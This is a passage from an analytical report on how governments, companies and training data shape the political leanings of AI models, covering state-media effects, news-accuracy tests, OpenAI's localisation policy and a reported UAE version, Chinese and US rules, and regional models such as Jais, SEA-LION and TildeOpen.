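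Li and colleagues also tested how reading state media affects a model's answers. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Articles from one claimant's state media moved the answers towards that country's claim, and the effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. On Crimea, for instance, Russian state media reported that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media reported that Russia "annexed" it. When the models read articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but no more accurate, measured against Wikipedia.

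### A government's line or a people's values

The usual remedy for Western bias in models is to train them on more text in local languages, as the Johannesburg Declaration asks. The studies of state media reveal a problem with this remedy. Where the government controls the press, much of the text in the local language contains what officials want people to believe. A model trained on it might seem well adapted to the country's culture while repeating the government's views.

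Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 45% of people in a country approve of the president, but 90% of the local-language pages that mention him are favourable, because his critics are in prison, silent or writing abroad in English. A model that reproduced the balance of those pages would overstate his support by 45 percentage points. Training it on more of the same text would make it more fluent but would not reduce this error.

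People under an authoritarian government do not necessarily disagree with it. Waight and colleagues measured whether answers were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English, but they did not test which answers were closer to public opinion or to the truth. English-language coverage of China has its own slant, and some of what sounds like the party line in Chinese may be what many Chinese people think. Surveys could help to separate public opinion from the party line, but fear distorts their results most under authoritarian governments, where the distinction is most important.

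Developers can at least find out who wrote their training text. Labels such as those in WorldStateMedia would let them give state-controlled articles less weight, or compare versions of a model trained with and without those articles. Tilde, a Latvian company, filtered the Russian text it used for its TildeOpen model. Filtering requires someone to decide which opinions are propaganda, which brings back the question of who speaks for a culture. Developers can also remove too much. A model trained without any official Uyghur text might lack information about what the government tells Uyghurs, which readers may well want to ask about.

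News organisations can more easily name the source. An AI summary that begins "Chinese state media report" lets readers in Lahore and Copenhagen judge the claim, whatever they think of the Chinese government. The influence that Waight and colleagues describe is worrying mainly because training separates claims from their sources.

### One test for news answers in 18 countries

Public broadcasters have tested the quality of AI systems' answers rather than the values they express. In a test the BBC published in February 2025, its journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger version with the BBC, in which 22 broadcasters from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Journalists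 in each country checked whether the answers were accurate, were supported by their sources, separated opinion from fact, and gave enough context.

The results came out in October 2025. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. These rates are for the systems of mid-2025 and may have changed a lot since. More important here, journalists working in Ukrainian, Portuguese and English could use the same criteria without first agreeing about religion, monarchy or the purpose of the press.

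All the broadcasters were in Europe (counting Georgia) or North America, where public broadcasters already share many standards. Having Xinhua, an independent Pakistani newspaper and the BBC assess the same answers would be a harder test. They might well agree on whether a quotation is genuine or a cited page supports a claim, since anyone can check the page. They would disagree more about what context an answer needs. In the earlier example of a police shooting that the national news agency denies, an answer that accurately reports the denial and links to it passes the check on sources. Whether it also needs to mention a local reporter's video of the shooting is a question of context, and an assessor who works for the national agency may not be free to say that it does.

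## AI systems adapted to one country's values

Researchers mostly find leanings in AI models that nobody admits to choosing, but sometimes a company or government chooses a system's values deliberately. This is often part of localisation, which means changing an AI system to fit one country's language, law, customs or politics. Some localisation is harmless, such as teaching a chatbot the Estonian school curriculum, but it can also make a chatbot describe a ruler the way the ruler wants.

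### What OpenAI allows to change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's policy on localisation. Few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most governments that want a national system have to adapt someone else's. OpenAI's first example is a trial version of ChatGPT that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods for students in Estonia.

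Under OpenAI's policy, a local version may differ in language and tone, but localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds. Some limits, based on human rights, apply wherever its models run. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use the models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

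In 2018 a court in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sentenced the activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, partly for insulting the country's "status and prestige" on social media. If someone in Dubai asks ChatGPT who he is, the answer can be in Gulf Arabic and use the rulers' formal titles, but it must not present only the government's account of the case. If Emirati law required OpenAI to remove criticism of the court, the user would see a notice that something was missing and could look for it elsewhere.

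In news, tone and substance are hard to separate. Many Arabic outlets call Palestinians who die in Israeli attacks *shuhada*, or martyrs, while an English-language agency would write "people killed". A local editor might consider the word ordinary respect for the dead, and a foreign editor a judgment about the war. OpenAI's policy has no rule for such words.

The exception for local law is a bigger weakness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the longer document the policy builds on, says that localisation should never override its more binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a parliament bans reporting on a trial, the ban changes the balance of facts in every answer about that trial, and OpenAI promises only to tell users that material has been removed. The policy therefore gives OpenAI grounds to refuse an official's informal request, but not a law. Telling users is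 still much better than removing the material silently, because readers who don't know that something is missing have no reason to look for it.

### The reported version for the UAE

On the day OpenAI published the policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, who is the president's brother. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would adapt the model through post-training, since retraining it from scratch would cost too much. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

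The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed source and is about what one side hoped for. Details were still under discussion, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI agreed to build a chatbot loyal to the monarchy.

The two sides have since announced other agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a text from the UAE's state news agency, describes agreements of 2 November 2026 on government, energy and investment. They include a five-year deal between OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to spread AI in government, business and education. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, cites a senior Abu Dhabi official as saying the partnership began early in the year, around the time of the reported talks.

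The government project turns regulations into a form that AI can read and use to help officials check permit applications. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, it is already used for food imports, and officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. This work has little to do with a chatbot's politics. The state agency's text doesn't mention a specially adapted ChatGPT, and neither side seems to have announced one.

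The clearest public difference between OpenAI's service in the UAE and elsewhere is that some customers can have their requests processed in data centres inside the country. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, shows that these customers will keep an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, after other workspaces lose it in December 2026. A newer model in the same series was not available for processing in the UAE when it was released. Local processing can give a government more control over its data, but it doesn't by itself change what the model writes about the government.

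### The plan and the policy, clause by clause

Only some of the rules that OpenAI describes as applying everywhere its models run actually do so. The promises about facts and notices cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. In the *Model Spec*, the company encourages organisations and outside developers to follow the same principles, "though we do not require it". A version of ChatGPT for government staff would very probably count as a product for an organisation.

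| OpenAI's commitment | Binding for a government version? | The reported UAE plan |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Yes | Depends on how officials use it |
| Safeguard individuals' privacy | Yes | No details reported |
| Local language and tone allowed | Yes | Fluent Emirati Arabic would fit |
| Same substance and balance of facts | Probably not | A pro-monarchy line could easily break this |
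| Notices about omitted or added content | Probably not | Planned for the public version; unknown for this one |

Even as the unnamed source described it, the plan might not break OpenAI's rules, because the clause that most people would quote against a pro-monarchy chatbot probably doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI gives organisations this freedom because a political party may want a chatbot that argues its case, and a novelist may want one that speaks as a dictator. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, which is supposed to keep any change visible. A user who gives the instruction knows about the change, but if a ministry gives it, a clerk who asks for a summary of foreign coverage of the Mansoor case may never learn that the instruction exists. In this case OpenAI would also adapt the model itself, so it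 could not say that it had merely sold a neutral tool that a customer configured.

OpenAI responds that anyone can still use the public ChatGPT, and the clerk could do so at home. But officials also write press releases, school materials and briefings for journalists. If they used the adapted chatbot for this, their readers would receive its political line without having used it themselves. If that happened widely enough, it might count as the large-scale manipulation that OpenAI bans everywhere. The policy doesn't define manipulation, so OpenAI would have to decide, and it has a financial interest in the decision. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that the UAE might help with a further $50 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise.

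OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also described the UAE as the first partner in a programme "rooted in democratic values". The country is a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's positions would be hard to reconcile with that description, though it would not break any specific promise.

These clauses date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and about questions with false premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". A reversal on localisation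 is therefore unlikely, but a comparison of the whole document doesn't show whether each clause survived.

If OpenAI refused such work, its best models would stay out of a propaganda project, but this might do little for Emirati readers. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among 17 partners in the federal government's AI platform, so the government has other suppliers. Making the clauses on facts and notices binding for governments would be more useful. An airline's chatbot can reasonably decline to discuss politics, but a state's chatbot can affect how officials describe the state to everyone else.

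### Rules on AI output in China and the United States

China makes upholding political values a legal condition for offering a chatbot. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The Communist Party lists twelve of these values, including democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and harmony. Many people abroad could endorse most of the list, though the party decides what the words mean.

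The measures cover services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that build or use generative models without offering them to the public there. Regulators can have foreign services blocked for not complying. The measures are called "interim" but have no expiry date.

A technical document from February 2024, followed by a national standard on the same subject in 2025, shows how developers are supposed to put this into practice. They must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroes. To satisfy the regulator, a chatbot therefore has to discuss many political subjects in acceptable terms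 rather than avoid them.

The first draft of the measures required AI output to be true and accurate. Under the final version, providers only have to take effective steps to improve accuracy. This change was sensible because no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be right. But the government didn't make the same allowance for political values, although a model can't follow those perfectly either. This kind of direct control probably explains much of the gap Waight and colleagues found between DeepSeek and an American model.

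The American rule works through government purchasing. An executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

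The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Suppliers can comply largely by disclosing documents such as their usage policies and evaluations, but not the model's weights. Like the Chinese measures, the order has no expiry date, but a later president could revoke it by signing a new order.

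The order's supporters can point to a real failure. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for pictures from 1943, and Google apologised and stopped it from generating images of people. A government may reasonably refuse to pay for a tool that falsifies history. But the order names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its account of DEI includes ideas like unconscious bias and systemic racism, on which scholars have published both serious and weak research. If an official asked for a summary of news reports about racial gaps in hiring, a cautious supplier might have trained its model to leave out the researchers' own explanation, which would make the summary less accurate and arguably less neutral.

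Companies might also sell one model to everybody because that is cheaper than maintaining two, and the order would then affect readers who have nothing to do with the government. Suppliers are under less pressure to change their models because they can comply by disclosing and explaining their existing choices. Still, the order gives officials a reason to question a model's politics, and a company with large federal contracts will probably take that into account.

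### Regional models

Some developers train models for languages that the big companies neglect. In August 2023, Inception (a G42 company), Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chip maker Cerebras released Jais, an Arabic and English model that anyone could download. Arabic text on the web was scarce, so the team machine-translated English books and English Wikipedia. These translations made up about 18 billion of the 72 billion distinct Arabic tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, or a quarter. A model trained this way can be fluent in Arabic and still get much of its information about the world from English sources.

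SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asia developed by AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme. AI Singapore says Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of the first version's training data, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. For later versions, it took models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba and trained them further on regional text. This saves a great deal of money, but the resulting models can keep leanings from the originals. Southeast Asia also has no single set of values to add, since the region includes communist Vietnam, mostly Muslim Indonesia, the mostly Catholic Philippines and the kingdom of Thailand.

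The makers of both models mainly wanted to improve performance in their languages, which can help a newsroom without settling any moral question. A tool that can transcribe Tagalog is better for a reporter in Manila. Developers make value judgments when they decide which texts to collect and which questions the model should decline. Jais's makers published the standing instructions they recommended for its chatbot version, such as avoiding adult content. Anyone who downloads the model can read and change those instructions.

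### How TildeOpen's makers filtered Russian text

The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, explain that leading models work much worse in languages such as Latvian than in English. They repeated text from smaller languages up to about two and a half times and gave languages more equal shares at the start and end of training. The finished dataset still had more than three times as much Russian as Latvian, so any problems in the Russian text could have a large effect.

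They say that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with propaganda, which then gets into language models. They removed it in two steps:

1. They blocked websites on lists of propaganda sources, relying on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to such sites.
2. They examined the remaining Russian text and still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. So they had a program sort the text into 200 topics by its vocabulary, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

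Waight and colleagues' findings on China support the second step, because a list of banned websites would miss official text copied onto other sites.

But this kind of program sorts documents by subject, not by which side they take. An article defending the invasion of Ukraine and one by an exiled Russian reporter about civilian deaths in Mariupol use many of the same words, so the filter could easily delete both. It could also delete both a gay Russian's account of police harassment and a state broadcaster's attack on gay people. The Russian government would also like to see less of the reporter's and the gay writer's work. Bergmanis and colleagues don't estimate how much of the deleted text was propaganda.

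They applied this topic filter only to Russian text, so the model learned about the war mainly from other languages, including Ukrainian and Polish. This is a decision about whose account of the war a model should learn from. Many people would consider it an improvement, and they may well be right, given how tightly Moscow controls its press. Roughly a third of people in Latvia speak mainly Russian at home, and they would notice the effects most.

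Using an official list also builds the regulator's judgment into the model. In December 2022 the Latvian regulator declared TV Rain, an independent Russian channel in exile that opposed the war, a threat to national security and cancelled its broadcasting licence. Its complaints included a presenter's remark that suggested the channel was helping Russian soldiers. But the case shows that a national regulator may restrict a critic of the Kremlin as well as the Kremlin's own outlets.

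Keeping all the Russian text would also have been a choice, since the model would have learned from whatever the Russian state paid to spread. A narrower filter would address both problems better. Tilde could keep articles from a list of independent Russian outlets and have Russian speakers with different views check a sample of the deleted documents. If they found 700 pieces of propaganda and 300 ordinary articles in a sample of 1,000, Tilde would at least know that about 30% of the deleted documents were ordinary articles.

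### Four questions about each case

The table shows who chose the values, whether users find out, whether they can use a different system, and whether the choice affects the facts in an answer or only how it is expressed.

| Case | Who chose? | Are users told? | Can they use another system? | Facts or manner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT under OpenAI's policy | OpenAI, and lawmakers in each country | Yes, in each affected answer, if OpenAI keeps its promise | Usually | Manner, plus any facts the law removes |
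| Reported UAE government version | OpenAI, G42 and the government | Not known | Yes, outside work | Possibly facts |
| China's measures | The government | The rules are public, but they don't require notices about omissions | Only with difficulty | Facts and manner |
| US order | The president | Suppliers disclose documents to agencies | Yes for the public, less so for officials at work | Meant to protect facts; may distort some |
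| Jais and SEA-LION | Developers with state backing | In technical documents | Yes | Mostly language and local knowledge |
| TildeOpen | A private company, partly using official lists | In a technical paper | Yes | The sources of facts on some subjects |

On the last question alone, TildeOpen is uncomfortably similar to the Chinese system, because in both cases someone removes political material to protect people from it. The two differ on the other questions. Tilde published its method, and a Russian speaker in Riga who dislikes the result can open ChatGPT or download a different model. Someone in Chengdu would need to get around the state's internet controls, and the person who wrote the chatbot's rules could be punished for ignoring the government. Judged by whether people can challenge or refuse a rule, China's measures are an imposition and Tilde's filter mostly isn't.

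Disclosure is less useful if it appears only in a technical paper. If a Latvian news app used TildeOpen to answer questions about the war, its readers wouldn't study the training data, so the publisher would have to tell them about the filter. Notices in the answers themselves, as OpenAI promises, are much more likely to reach the people who need them.

The people who read the answers didn't make the choice in any of these cases. OpenAI's public survey came closest to asking them, but the company kept the final decision. Readers don't need a vote on every detail if they have real alternatives. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because some open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Such models help people who know about them and have reason to distrust the official one, but not someone who reads a ministry's statement without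 knowing that a chatbot drafted it.

A handful of cases can't show how common such adaptation is. They became known because a company published a policy, a government passed a rule or somebody talked to a reporter. If an official privately asked a supplier for a small change and the supplier agreed, there might be no public record. The documents are also weak evidence of what the systems write, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

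A direct comparison would be better evidence. Researchers could ask the public ChatGPT and a government version the same 200 questions about Emirati news, in the same language and on the same day, repeating each question several times to measure random variation. Assessors who didn't know which version wrote each answer would then look for missing facts. If the public version left out an important fact in 28 answers and the government version did so in 30, the gap could easily be chance. If the counts were 28 and 90, the gap would be hard to explain as a difference in tone. Outsiders can't log in to a system built for officials, so they would need permission from OpenAI or the government to run this test.
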